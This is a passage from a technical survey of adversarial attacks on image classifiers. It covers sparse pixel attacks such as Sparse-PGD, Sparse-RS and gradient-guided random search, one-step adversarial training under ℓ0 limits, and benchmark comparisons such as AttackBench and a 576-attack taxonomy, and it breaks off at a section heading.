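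Although the thresholds hide weaknesses, the trained network also learned something else that protects it against ℓ∞ perturbations. When Mądry and colleagues built similar filters into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image. The trained network's accuracy under ℓ2 PGD, however, is weak evidence of robustness to ℓ2 perturbations in general.

To test whether robustness carries over, researchers have to attack the same network under each norm with methods suited to that norm. *Auto-ART* (2026) does this for ten networks from the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard. It uses FGSM and two forms of PGD for ℓ∞, the Carlini–Wagner attack and DeepFool for ℓ2, and a separate attack for ℓ1, and concludes that testing several norms exposes worst-case failures that testing only one misses. Its ℓ2 budgets also need care, because they go up to 2.0, four times the budget on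 RobustBench's ℓ2 leaderboard. A perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image, so every perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 2.0 lies outside the set that these networks trained on.

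## Attacks designed to change as few pixels as possible

JSMA was an early greedy attack of this kind, but its search through pairs of pixels took too much computation on large images. More recent attacks limit the number of changed pixels to k and let each of those pixels take any valid value. PGD works well for choosing the new values, but choosing which pixels to change is a discrete problem that gradients help with only indirectly.

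### Why an ℓ0 limit is hard for gradient methods

The set of perturbations that change at most k pixels is not convex, so a straight line between two members can leave the set. For example, with two pixels and k = 1, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both in the set, but their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), is not, because it changes both pixels. If the limit is on the ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm instead, the midpoint of two perturbations within the limit is always within it too.

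PGD takes a short step and then projects the result back into the allowed set. Under an ℓ0 limit, the projection keeps the k largest changes and sets the others to zero. Suppose k = 1, the current perturbation is (0.8, 0) and the gradient is (1, 3), so the second pixel looks three times as useful as the first. Adding a tenth of the gradient gives (0.9, 0.3), and the projection removes the change to the second pixel. The same thing happens at the next step, so the attack never switches to the second pixel. A much longer step would make the switch, but it would rely on the gradient staying accurate over a longer distance. Zhong and Liu (2024) report in *Sparse-PGD* that PGD₀, which applies PGD directly to an ℓ0 limit, is very likely to get stuck in local maxima.

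Changing even a single pixel can produce a large ℓ2 perturbation. Turning one colour pixel from black to white gives an ℓ2 norm of √3 ≈ 1.73, almost the same as the maximum of 1.74 that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows over a whole CIFAR-10 image. Changing twenty pixels this way gives a norm of 7.7.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) puts a bound on the resulting error. Let m be the margin, which is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit, so that the attack succeeds when m falls below zero. Suppose the attacker changes one pixel with C colour channels by v, and let g be the gradient of m with respect to that pixel. The linear estimate of the change in the margin is g · v. The true change, Δm, satisfies

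|Δm − g · v| ≤ λ‖v‖₂²/2 ≤ λC/2,

where λ limits how quickly the pixel's gradient can change as its value changes. The proof follows the pixel from its old value to its new one. After a fraction t of the way, the gradient differs from g by at most λt‖v‖₂, and integrating over t gives the factor of one half.

With three channels and λ = 0.2, the error for a full-range change can reach 0.3, so changing a pixel is guaranteed to lower the margin only if the gradient predicts a drop of more than 0.3. For a change of 8/255 in each channel, the bound is about 1,000 times smaller. ReLU networks satisfy the smoothness condition only piecewise, and the paper does not estimate λ, so the lemma explains how the gradient can fail but cannot be used to predict where it will.

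### Counting pixels and counting colour channels

In an RGB image, a limit on pixels is looser than the same limit on features, which are the individual colour-channel values. Any perturbation that changes k features stays within a limit of k pixels, which allows up to 3k features to change. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) converts a budget of 120 pixels into 360 features.

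Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, treat limits on pixels and limits on features as different threat models that are not directly comparable. They ran the same attack on CIFAR-10 networks with k = 24 under each limit. Against a network trained for ℓ2 robustness, the error rate was 85.7% with 24 pixels and 63.4% with 24 features. Against one trained for ℓ1 robustness, the rates were 81.0% and 38.3%. Treating the two counts as equivalent could therefore make the same attack seem far weaker when the limit is on features. The budgets below count pixels unless stated otherwise.

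### Sparse-PGD

Sparse-PGD splits the perturbation into two parts, δ = p ⊙ m, where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The magnitude p contains a proposed change for every channel of every pixel. The mask m (earlier, m denoted the margin) has one entry per pixel, equal to 1 for the k pixels the attack changes and 0 for the rest. Mask entries can't move gradually from 0 to 1, so the attack keeps a continuous score for each pixel and rebuilds the mask from those scores.

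The attack on one image runs as follows:

1. Set the magnitudes and scores at random.
2. Pass the scores through a sigmoid function, which maps them to between 0 and 1, and select the k pixels with the highest values.
3. Compute the loss and its gradient at x + p ⊙ m.
4. Move the magnitudes by a fixed step in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clip them so that every altered pixel stays valid.
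5. Move the scores along their own gradient, scaled to a fixed length, and rebuild the mask.
6. Stop if the label has changed. If the mask has stayed the same for three steps in a row, draw new random scores.

Step 4 is ordinary ℓ∞ PGD, because the only limit on each magnitude is the valid range. In step 5, selecting the top k has no useful derivative, so Zhong and Liu ignore the selection when computing the gradient and use only the sigmoid's derivative.

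This design avoids the problem in the two-pixel example because a newly selected pixel enters at its full stored magnitude and does not have to grow from zero. Suppose three greyscale pixels have sigmoid values of 0.70, 0.66 and 0.20 and stored magnitudes of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5. With k = 1, the perturbation is (0.4, 0, 0). If the next update changes the first two sigmoid values to 0.67 and 0.69, the perturbation becomes (0, 0.9, 0).

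The attack can update the perturbation magnitudes using either of two gradients. The projected gradient updates only the magnitudes of the k pixels in the current mask. The unprojected gradient updates all magnitudes, including those of pixels that might enter the mask later. Zhong and Liu found that neither was always better, and they run both when evaluating a model.

The altered pixels are usually visible, because nothing limits the size of each change. Zhong and Liu also tested attacks with an ℓ∞ limit, confining the changes to a fixed shape. They used an ordinary network for 100 ImageNet classes, with 83.0% clean accuracy. When the projected attack could change a circle of 208 pixels, accuracy fell to 47.2% with a limit of 8/255 per value, and to 9.0% with a limit of 64/255. When it could change a letter "A" of 1,747 pixels, accuracy fell to 3.8% at 8/255. The attacker could make up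 for smaller changes by using more pixels.

### Sparse-RS and misleading gradients

Sparse-RS uses random search and needs only the network's output scores. It starts with k random pixels and sets each of their channels to 0 or 1 at random. At each step, it swaps some of these pixels for new ones with new random colours, and keeps the result only if the loss falls. For an untargeted attack, this loss is usually the margin. The method swaps fewer pixels per step as the search goes on.

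Random search can work because many different sets of pixels may fool the same network. Croce and colleagues analysed a linear classifier with d binary features, where an attacker who could not see the weights would need about d queries to estimate them all. If any k of the M most useful features will do, and the search swaps one at a time, the expected number of queries is below

(d − k) k (ln k + 2)/(M − k).

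For a 224 × 224 colour image, d is 150,528. With k = 50 and M = 3,000, the bound is about 15,000 queries, a tenth of d. If only the best 60 features were acceptable, the bound would be about 4.4 million queries.

In their ImageNet experiments, Croce and colleagues allowed 50 changed pixels, about 0.1% of the image, and 10,000 queries. Sparse-RS produced an error rate of 98.2% on a VGG network and 95.8% on a ResNet-50. PGD₀ reached only 87.0% and 81.2%, although it had access to the weights. A simplified JSMA that ranked pixels by the cross-entropy gradient reached 42.6% and 39.6%.

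Zhong and Liu combined Sparse-RS with the two versions of Sparse-PGD in Sparse-AutoAttack (sAA), which is modelled on AutoAttack. Each attack runs for up to 10,000 iterations, and an image counts as robust only if all three fail. The table shows the robust accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks when an attack can change at most 20 pixels. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against stability under attack.

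| How the network was trained | PGD₀ | Sparse-PGD, better version | Sparse-RS | sAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| For ℓ∞ robustness (PORT) | 21.4% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| For ℓ2 robustness (PORT) | 17.2% | 5.8% | 10.5% | 4.9% |
| For ℓ1 robustness (ℓ1-APGD) | 39.8% | 17.9% | 25.0% | 16.9% |
| TRADES with PGD₀ | 61.1% | 27.3% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| TRADES with Sparse-PGD | 86.1% | 81.7% | 61.8% | 61.7% |

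In the last two rows, random search beats the gradient attacks by a wide margin, which is a sign of gradient masking. The network trained against PGD₀ looked robust to that attack, but Sparse-RS reduced its accuracy to 4.9%. On the network trained against Sparse-PGD, random search succeeded on about 24% of the images that the better gradient version missed.

But Zhong and Liu found that Sparse-PGD was much stronger than Sparse-RS on most networks when the attacks ran for fewer than 1,000 iterations. Adversarial training needs an attack that works quickly because it has to attack every batch of images. They could train against Sparse-PGD with only 20 steps per batch, while training against 20 steps of Sparse-RS gave almost no robustness.

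Sparse-RS needs one forward pass per iteration, while Sparse-PGD also needs a backward pass. But when Zhong and Liu timed the attacks on 1,000 images, Sparse-RS took 59 minutes and the projected Sparse-PGD took 42. The running time of these implementations evidently depends on more than the number of passes through the network.

### Proposing with the gradient and accepting by the loss

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* treats every pixel attack as a search that proposes changes and accepts or rejects each one. Sparse-PGD uses the gradient to propose changes and accepts all of them, even those that make the loss worse. Sparse-RS proposes changes without using the gradient and checks each one against the loss. The paper's own attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), uses the gradient to propose changes and accepts only those that improve the true loss.

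The paper first tested how well gradients predict the effect of changing one more pixel. The correlation between predicted and true changes in the margin was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, and −0.21 to 0.04 on five ImageNet networks. For a robust ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the gradient predicted that changing the top 0.1% of unused pixels would lower the margin by 0.074 on average, but changing them raised it by 0.020. The linear estimate was least reliable for the pixels with the largest gradients.

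Predictions about which current pixels to drop were often better. On the four robust ImageNet networks, the rank correlation with the true effect was 0.63 to 0.65 for dropping a pixel, against 0.06 to 0.12 for adding one. GRS therefore follows the two rankings to different degrees:

1. Start from k random pixels with random values, and compute the loss and its gradient.
2. Estimate how much each unused pixel would lower the margin at its best extreme colour, and how much each current pixel contributes.
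3. Draw new pixels with a weak preference for high estimates, and draw the same number of current pixels to drop with a stronger preference for low contributions.
4. Set each channel of a new pixel to 0 or 1 according to the sign of its gradient.
5. Compute the true loss, and keep the new set only if the loss has improved for the attacker.
6. Do not propose the same pixel again until the attack has accepted a change or is running out of candidates.

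GRS favours pixels with higher estimates by drawing each pixel with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the standardised estimate and T is a temperature. It uses T = 4 for adding pixels and T = 1 for dropping them. A pixel whose estimate is two standard deviations above the mean is 1.6 times as likely to be drawn as an average one at T = 4, and 7.4 times as likely at T = 1.

A simple model in the paper shows how much checking the loss helps when the gradient carries no information. Suppose an image has 1,024 pixels, 50 of which are helpful, and the attack must find a set of 20 pixels that includes ten helpful ones. A search that accepts every step finds such a set at most about once in 70 million steps, while one that swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps.

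The CIFAR-10 tests covered an ordinary network, with limits of 5 and 10 pixels, and 11 robust networks, with a limit of 20. Five of the robust networks were trained against ℓ∞ attacks, four against ℓ2 attacks and two against Sparse-PGD, one of these with TRADES. On ImageNet, the paper tested an ordinary ResNet-50, three ℓ∞-robust ResNets and a robust transformer, XCiT-S12, with limits of 20, 50 and 100 pixels. Each attack ran for 10,000 iterations. The table gives robust accuracy for some of these tests.

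| Network | Pixels | Sparse-PGD, better version | Sparse-RS | sAA | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 5 | 8.7% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ (Gowal) | 20 | 9.4% | 7.2% | 6.3% | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 (Sehwag) | 20 | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES with Sparse-PGD | 20 | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 50 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
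| ImageNet, ℓ∞ ResNet-50 (Salman) | 50 | 10.5% | 9.5% | 7.6% | 7.7% |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S12 | 20 | 48.0% | 51.2% | 46.1% | 44.6% |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S12 | 50 | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S12 | 100 | 15.8% | 34.0% | 14.7% | 14.5% |

The paper's main comparison covers 18 settings: 13 on CIFAR-10 and the five ImageNet networks at 50 pixels. GRS was significantly stronger than sAA in eight, not significantly different in nine, and weaker in one, the ℓ2 network in the table. Outside the main comparison, GRS was also weaker on the ordinary ResNet-50 at 100 pixels, where accuracy fell to 0.9% under GRS and 0.3% under sAA. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, 10,000 steps of GRS use three units of computation per image, while sAA uses up to seven.

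Checking the loss before accepting a proposal was the most important part of GRS's design. When GRS accepted every proposal, robust accuracy on the ordinary ResNet-50 rose from 3.3% to 27.3% with the same pixel limit and gradients. Across the five ImageNet networks, the increase was between 9.1 and 24.0 points. Combining GRS with sAA fooled more images than either attack alone, lowering accuracy on XCiT-S12 at 50 pixels to 23.4%.

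The comparison is less fair to σ-zero, a minimum-norm attack that minimises the number of changed features. The paper scored σ-zero by the number of changed pixels and gave it no target budget. The nine CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench kept 19% to 37% accuracy under σ-zero, but part of the gap in this comparison could arise because σ-zero minimises features rather than pixels.

### Sparsity under norms close to ℓ1

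An ℓ1 budget encourages sparse perturbations without requiring them. A budget of 12 on a CIFAR-10 image lets an attacker change 12 colour values by the full range, or all 3,072 values by about one level on a 256-level scale. The attack's search method partly determines how sparse the perturbation is.

Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, tested values of p from 1 to 2 on nine network designs and four image datasets. They attacked each network after ordinary training and after adversarial training. For each combination, they chose the ε that reduced accuracy to a third of its clean value. This made the attacks about equally effective, so they could focus on comparing the shape of the perturbations.

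They measured sparsity mainly with the Gini index and the Hoyer measure, which are higher when a few large changes make up most of the perturbation. For n features, the Hoyer measure is

(√n − ‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂)/(√n − 1).

The Hoyer measure is 1 when only one feature changes and 0 when all change equally. For δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0), it is 0.60. Changing both zeros to 0.01 doubles the ℓ0 count from 2 to 4 but lowers the Hoyer measure only to 0.56. Changes too small to see therefore have little effect on the Hoyer measure, while each adds as much to the ℓ0 count as a large change does.

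For a linear score, the best perturbation becomes more concentrated as p falls towards 1. The measured perturbations followed this pattern only roughly. Sparsity generally fell as p rose, but both measures had a peak near p = 1.3, which was their maximum for adversarially trained networks. Duhme and colleagues attribute the irregularity mainly to their switch from ℓ1-APGD at p = 1 to a Frank–Wolfe attack for larger p. But that switch occurs between p = 1 and p = 1.01, so it does not explain the peak near 1.3 in the Frank–Wolfe results.

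ℓ1-APGD is an ℓ1 version of APGD. It takes a step in a limited number of features and projects the result back into the budget. A Frank–Wolfe attack needs no projection. At each step, it finds the allowed perturbation that best follows the current gradient and moves part of the way towards it. At p = 1.01, this target is very concentrated. Before any feature reaches the end of its range, one whose gradient is 10% below the largest gets a change only 0.00003 times as big.

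By the ℓ0 count, ℓ1-APGD changed more pixels than the Frank–Wolfe attack with p = 1.01 on most models. (One sentence in the paper gives the opposite order for the other sparsity measures, but its description of those results elsewhere agrees with the count.) The small difference in p is unlikely to explain this, because the two norms differ by at most about 8% on an image with 3,072 values. Duhme and colleagues conclude that sparsity depends on the optimiser as well as the norm. They point to the closed-form step in ℓ1-APGD but did not test it separately.

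An attack's norm is therefore not enough to predict how sparse its perturbations will be. If a study compares "ℓ1 attacks" with "ℓ2 attacks" using one algorithm for each, its results may reflect the algorithms as much as the norms. Sparsity also depends on the network. After adversarial training, ℓp attacks with p near 1 generally had to change more pixels, and on some networks they changed almost the whole image.

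### Rougher losses and one-step training

Fast adversarial training replaces the multi-step attack on each batch with a single step. This works poorly under an ℓ0 limit. Zhong and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks against one or 20 steps of Sparse-PGD and tested them with sAA limited to changing 20 pixels. With standard adversarial training, robust accuracy was 0.0% after one-step training and 36.2% after 20-step training. With TRADES, the figures were 31.0% and 61.7%.

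The networks that failed had learned to resist only the one-step attack, much as FGSM training can produce a network that PGD always fools. One of them correctly classified 77.5% of clean images and 90.4% of images altered by the one-step attack. When Zhong and colleagues scaled these perturbations down, accuracy never fell below 69.1% at any size they tried. Yet sAA fooled the network on every image. Because changing the perturbation size did not expose the weakness, they concluded that the one-step attack had chosen the wrong pixels. Common remedies for the same failure under ℓ∞ adjust perturbation size, and they did not solve the problem here.

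The second difficulty is that the training loss is rougher. Roughness here refers to how the loss under attack changes with the network's weights, whereas the lemma about single pixels concerned changes in the image. Let G(θ) be the gradient of the loss under attack with respect to the weights θ. For two sets of weights with worst perturbations δ₁ and δ₂, Zhong and colleagues prove that

‖G(θ₁) − G(θ₂)‖ ≤ A‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + B‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ + D,

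where A, B and D depend on how smooth the network is. The last two terms need not vanish as the weights get closer together. A tiny update can make a different set of pixels the worst one, and the training gradient can then jump.

Such jumps can be much larger under an ℓ0 limit, because two sparse perturbations that fully change separate sets of 120 pixels can be as far as 26.8 apart in ℓ2 distance. The maximum distance is 6.9 for an ℓ1 budget of 24, 3.5 for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and 1 for an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

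Zhong and colleagues also measured the curvature of the training loss and found it higher under ℓ0 than under the other three norms, even with a limit of one pixel. The distance between perturbations may not explain that result alone, because two single-pixel perturbations are at most 2.4 apart in ℓ2, which is less than the maximum for the ℓ∞ budget. Curvature increased with the number of pixels allowed in training. During one-step training, accuracy on clean images fluctuated sharply, as one would expect if small weight updates could change the loss abruptly.

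Training with a larger pixel limit than the one used for testing gives the attack a better chance of including the right pixels, but it also makes the loss rougher. With a training limit of 120 pixels, one network's clean accuracy fell to 32.5%. Even 20-step training failed in the same way unless each attack stopped as soon as it changed the label.

Zhong and colleagues smoothed the loss by replacing the single correct label with soft labels, which spread some probability over other classes, and by mixing the loss on clean images with the loss on attacked ones. Mixing the losses without soft labels gave only 2.6% robust accuracy. The best combination also added random noise to the training images. It reached 63.0% when trained with one-step attacks, compared with 65.5% for 20-step training with the same additions, and training took 50 minutes instead of more than five hours. The one-step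 network's clean accuracy was 82.5%, below the 89.8% of the original 20-step TRADES network. The robust accuracies come from sAA, and GRS later lowered the result for the original TRADES network by about three points, so the 63.0% may be somewhat too high as well.

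## Comparisons that give every attack the same conditions

Researchers who introduce a new attack usually also choose the networks, settings and computing limits for the older attacks they compare it with. Two large studies instead ran every attack under common rules. AttackBench, which Cinà and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, compares published attacks and their software implementations on image classifiers. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022), Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues split known attacks into components, recombined them into 576 attacks and ranked these on images, phishing websites, malware and network traffic.

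### One limit on passes through the model

AttackBench allows each attack 2,000 forward and backward passes in total per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. The benchmark counts passes with a wrapper around the network, which avoids editing the attack's code. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack keeps running but makes no more progress. The wrapper also saves the smallest successful perturbation, so an implementation that returns its last point instead of its best one is not penalized.

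For fixed-budget attacks such as FGSM and PGD, Cinà and colleagues search for the smallest ε that works on each image. They double ε after a failure and halve it after a success until they have lower and upper limits, then narrow the range by bisection. The whole search must fit within the 2,000 passes, so if it tries ten values of ε, PGD gets about 100 steps for each. FGSM uses only 40 forward and 20 backward passes in total.

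All attacks are untargeted. They run with their default settings, except for the Carlini–Wagner attack, whose default search far exceeds the limit and had to be shortened.

### The optimality score

For each attack and network, AttackBench plots robust accuracy against ε. The curve starts at the clean accuracy ρ and falls as ε grows. A better attack makes the curve fall sooner, so the area under it is smaller.

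The benchmark compares this area with that of a combined attack, which uses the smallest perturbation that any tested attack found for each image. Let ε₀ be the smallest budget at which the combined attack fools the network on every image. The score, called local optimality, is

(ρε₀ − area for the attack) / (ρε₀ − area for the combined attack),

with both areas measured from 0 to ε₀. The product ρε₀ is the area for an attack that never succeeds, so such an attack scores 0. An attack that matches the smallest known perturbation on every image scores 100%.

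Suppose two attacks on five images find these distances:

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (already misclassified) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 8 | 5 | 5 |

Here ρ is 0.8 and ε₀ is 5, so ρε₀ is 4. The area under each curve equals the mean distance, with any distance above 5 counted as 5. The areas are 2.6 for A, 2.8 for B and 2.2 for the combined attack. A scores 1.4/1.8 = 78% and B scores 1.2/1.8 = 67%.

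A's poor result on image 5 doesn't lower its score, because a distance of 8 counts the same as 5. If a sixth image needed a distance of 40 from both attacks, ε₀ would rise to 40, and A would score 96.6% and B 98.0%. A single very resistant image can therefore push all the scores towards 100% and reverse their order, so small differences between high scores are weak evidence that one attack is better.

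The final ranking uses global optimality, the average of the local scores over all networks. A score of 100% would mean only that no other tested attack had found a smaller perturbation.

### Which attacks came closest to the best result

Cinà and colleagues tested attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, using the full test set. The first network had no defence, and the second had Zhang and colleagues' certified defence, which mathematically guarantees robustness up to some perturbation size. Stutz and colleagues had trained the third to resist unfamiliar types of attack, and Wang and colleagues had trained the fourth on attacked images with data augmentation. The fifth had Xiao and colleagues' k-winners-take-all defence, which obscures the gradients. For ImageNet, Cinà and colleagues used 5,000 images, an undefended ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained networks.

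The published version includes 20 attacks and 102 implementations of them: 6 for ℓ0, 21 for ℓ1, 42 for ℓ2 and 33 for ℓ∞. All 102 ran on CIFAR-10 and 35 on ImageNet. That makes 650 combinations of implementation and network, although the paper gives a total of 815. The table shows the two highest-ranked attacks for each norm.

| Norm | CIFAR-10, first | CIFAR-10, second | ImageNet, first | ImageNet, second |
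|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | FMN, 85.3% | σ-zero, 99.8% | FMN, 87.5% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 90.9% | APGD, 98.0% | PDPGD, 97.3% |
| ℓ2 | DDN, 92.9% | APGD, 92.9% | DDN, 98.6% | Targeted APGD, 98.1% |
| ℓ∞ | Targeted APGD, 97.6% | APGD, 97.5% | Targeted APGD, 99.2% | PDPGD and FMN, 98.2% |

FMN, DDN and PDPGD are minimum-norm attacks. FMN and DDN shrink the allowed perturbation after a success and enlarge it after a failure, while PDPGD adjusts how much weight it puts on keeping the perturbation small. APGD is a fixed-budget attack, but it does about as well as these methods when combined with a search over ε.

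The ℓ0 ranking has the weakest reference because it includes only six implementations of five attacks. σ-zero's 98.4% mainly reflects that it beat the four other attacks. The ranking omits Sparse-RS and Sparse-PGD, and JSMA appears in the list of attacks but not in the results.

On the CIFAR-10 networks under ℓ∞, FGSM scored 62.9% and PGD 93.2%. With no limit on ε, FGSM succeeded on 97.6% of images, so its score is low mostly because it needs larger perturbations. The gap between the two attacks was widest on the undefended network, where FGSM scored 56.2% and PGD 96.9%, and narrowest on the certified one, where they scored 84.1% and 94.2%.

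A global score can hide a serious weakness. The best implementation of FAB, the minimum-norm attack in AutoAttack, scored at least 96% under ℓ∞ on four of the CIFAR-10 networks, but only 0.6% on Xiao's. Its average of 78% keeps it out of the top five, although it is an excellent choice against the other four.

Nearly all the leading attacks normalise the gradient, so its size does not determine the size of the step. Many also reduce the step size during the search, and none of the attacks that rank first uses a fixed one. Cinà and colleagues take this as evidence that reducing the step size helps. The evidence is indirect, because these attacks also differ from the rest in several other ways.

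### One attack in several software libraries

The extended version of the paper lists every implementation's score on each network. The results for ℓ∞ PGD show how much the choice of software library can matter:

| Implementation | Undefended | Zhang | Stutz | Xiao | Wang | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, AdvLib | 96.9% | 94.2% | 97.3% | 81.9% | 95.9% | 93.2% |
| PGD, Foolbox | 95.4% | 93.4% | 96.5% | 76.0% | 94.6% | 91.2% |
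| PGD, TorchAttacks | 88.6% | 94.5% | 85.1% | 80.9% | 97.8% | 89.4% |
| PGD, DeepRobust | 86.0% | 94.7% | 85.4% | 81.7% | 97.9% | 89.1% |
| PGD, ART | 77.4% | 95.0% | 85.3% | 86.6% | 96.8% | 88.2% |
| FGSM, all five libraries | 56.2% | 84.1% | 62.1% | 51.8% | 60.3% | 62.9% |

FGSM scored the same in every library that had it, since it has almost no settings apart from ε. PGD's score varied by up to 19.5 points on a single network. The last three PGD implementations did worse than the first two on the undefended and Stutz networks but slightly better on the Zhang and Wang networks.

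A default step size that does not shrink with ε would explain this pattern. The undefended and Stutz networks need only perturbations below about 0.015 and 0.005 respectively. A step of 2/255 (about 0.008) is too coarse for many of those images but small enough for networks that need larger perturbations. A result for "PGD" could therefore depend partly on a setting that the paper does not report.

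Other attacks varied even more. BIM, which repeats the FGSM step without a random start, averaged 88% in Foolbox and 23% in ART on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2. APGD's ℓ1 score fell from 90.9% to 26% in ART, partly because ART restarts the attack five times by default, while the original code runs it once. The extra runs used up the limit on passes before the search reached smaller values of ε, so ART's version might do much better with a higher limit.

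Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, APGD scored 97.0% in AdvLib and 39.1% in its original implementation. Cinà and colleagues note that AdvLib used the DLR loss and the original used cross-entropy. The difference in loss function probably does not explain the whole gap, since the two versions scored 96.2% and 97.5% on CIFAR-10. The paper also reports a 59.7-point gap under ℓ2 on ImageNet, but its ranking table lists the two versions as giving similar results there.

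Some implementations of FAB and the Carlini–Wagner attack compute the gradients of two logits separately and then subtract them. Subtracting the logits first would give the same result with one backward pass instead of two. If each step also takes one forward pass, the extra backward pass reduces the number of steps that fit within the limit from 1,000 to about 667.

The paper claims to have found five programming errors and describes three, all of which cause crashes:

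- The original code for the Brendel–Bethge attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original, crashes unless every image in the batch is misclassified at the start.
- DeepFool in TorchAttacks crashes if a label equals the number of classes.
- The ℓ0 version of FMN in Foolbox crashes during projection.

A failure without an error message can do more harm, because a user may mistake it for robustness. On the undefended network, APGD in TorchAttacks made one forward pass and no backward passes. Its 5.2% success rate was just the share of images the network already got wrong. When Cinà and colleagues attacked images one at a time, APGD in TorchAttacks worked as well as the other versions, with a score of about 98.5%, so the problem was probably in how it handled batches.

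The extended tables list an optimality of 66% for the failed run, although the formula gives zero for an attack that changes no labels. Scores for implementations with low success rates are therefore unreliable. This problem does not affect the leading attacks, because each succeeded on more than 98% of images.

AttackBench gives every attack the same networks, images and number of passes, so its results mostly reflect how well each attack searches for a small perturbation. The results also depend on each attack's default settings and code. The differences between PGD implementations are larger than most gaps between leading attacks.

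### Splitting an attack into a surface and a traveler

Sheatsley and colleagues avoided differences between libraries by building every attack in one framework. They divided each attack into a surface and a traveler. The surface determines what the attack differentiates and how it ranks features. It consists of the Jacobian, a loss, an optional saliency map and a norm that sets the shape of each step. The traveler moves the input, using an optimiser, an optional random start and an optional change of variables, such as the tanh formula in the Carlini–Wagner attack.

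| Attack | Loss | Saliency map | Step norm | Random start | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | Cross-entropy | None | ℓ∞ | No | Plain gradient steps |
| PGD | Cross-entropy | None | ℓ∞ | Yes | Plain gradient steps |
| JSMA | None | JSMA's own | ℓ0 | No | Plain gradient steps |
| Carlini–Wagner | Its own | None | ℓ2 | No | Adam |

FGSM is a single step of BIM, and the study includes it only in its repeated form, as BIM. PGD differs from BIM only in its random start. JSMA has the same traveler as BIM but a different surface. The Carlini–Wagner attack uses the optimiser Adam, which adapts the step size separately for each feature.

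Four losses, three saliency-map options, three norms, four optimisers and two yes-or-no choices give 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 576 attacks. Eight of these were already known. One of the new attacks applies JSMA's single-feature step to the cross-entropy gradient.

To fit JSMA into this scheme, Sheatsley and colleagues made it untargeted and had it choose one feature at a time instead of searching over pairs. For each feature, let a be the derivative of the true class's output and b the sum of the derivatives of the other outputs. The feature's score is |a| · b if a and b have opposite signs, and zero otherwise. The attack raises a feature with a positive score, such as 6 when a = −2 and b = 3, and lowers one with a negative score, such as −6 when a = 2 and b = −3. The study's JSMA results apply to this simplified version.

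On MNIST, the modified JSMA had to change 17% of the pixels to bring accuracy below 1%. The best ℓ0 attacks needed 10%, or about 78 pixels. One of them used the DLR loss and plain gradient steps, without a saliency map. JSMA ranked 30th out of 192 ℓ0 attacks in the paper's table (32nd in the text). About two-thirds of these attacks never brought accuracy below 1%.

The known ℓ∞ attacks were closer to the best. BIM needed a budget of 0.28 and PGD 0.29, compared with 0.22 for the best attacks. Adding DeepFool's saliency map to BIM, with no other change, reduced the budget it needed to 0.22.

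### A budget that includes time

Sheatsley and colleagues also charge attacks for their running time. The cost of an adversarial example is

B = ‖δ‖ₚ + θT,

where T is the time the attack took and θ sets the importance of time. They used the ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, each with values of θ from 0 to 2. With θ = 0, only the size of the perturbation counts, as in most studies.

Suppose one attack finds a perturbation of size 0.2 with T = 0.3, and another finds one of size 0.3 with T = 0.05. The slower attack has a lower cost when θ is below 0.4, and the faster one has a lower cost above that. But T depends on hardware. If a faster machine halves T, time adds half as much to the cost at the same θ. The study can show that rankings change when the cost includes time, but its values of θ don't have the same meaning on other machines.

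Each attack produces a curve of accuracy against total budget. The Pareto Ensemble Attack (PEA) takes the lowest accuracy that any of the 576 attacks achieved at each budget. The study ranks each attack by the area between its curve and the PEA's. No single attack matched the PEA at every budget.

No single tested attack does better than the PEA, but the PEA is easier to match than AttackBench's combined attack because it uses one attack for the whole set of images at each budget, while AttackBench uses the best attack for each image. In the five-image example, A and B each leave 60% accuracy at a budget of 2, so the PEA also gives 60%. Choosing the best attack for each image leaves 40%, because A fools image 2 and B fools image 3.

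Ranking by area also avoids a problem with the 1% threshold. DeepFool and FAB made MNIST accuracy fall almost vertically at a tiny budget but never brought it below 1%, so both counted as complete failures under the threshold rule.

### How far the rankings carry over

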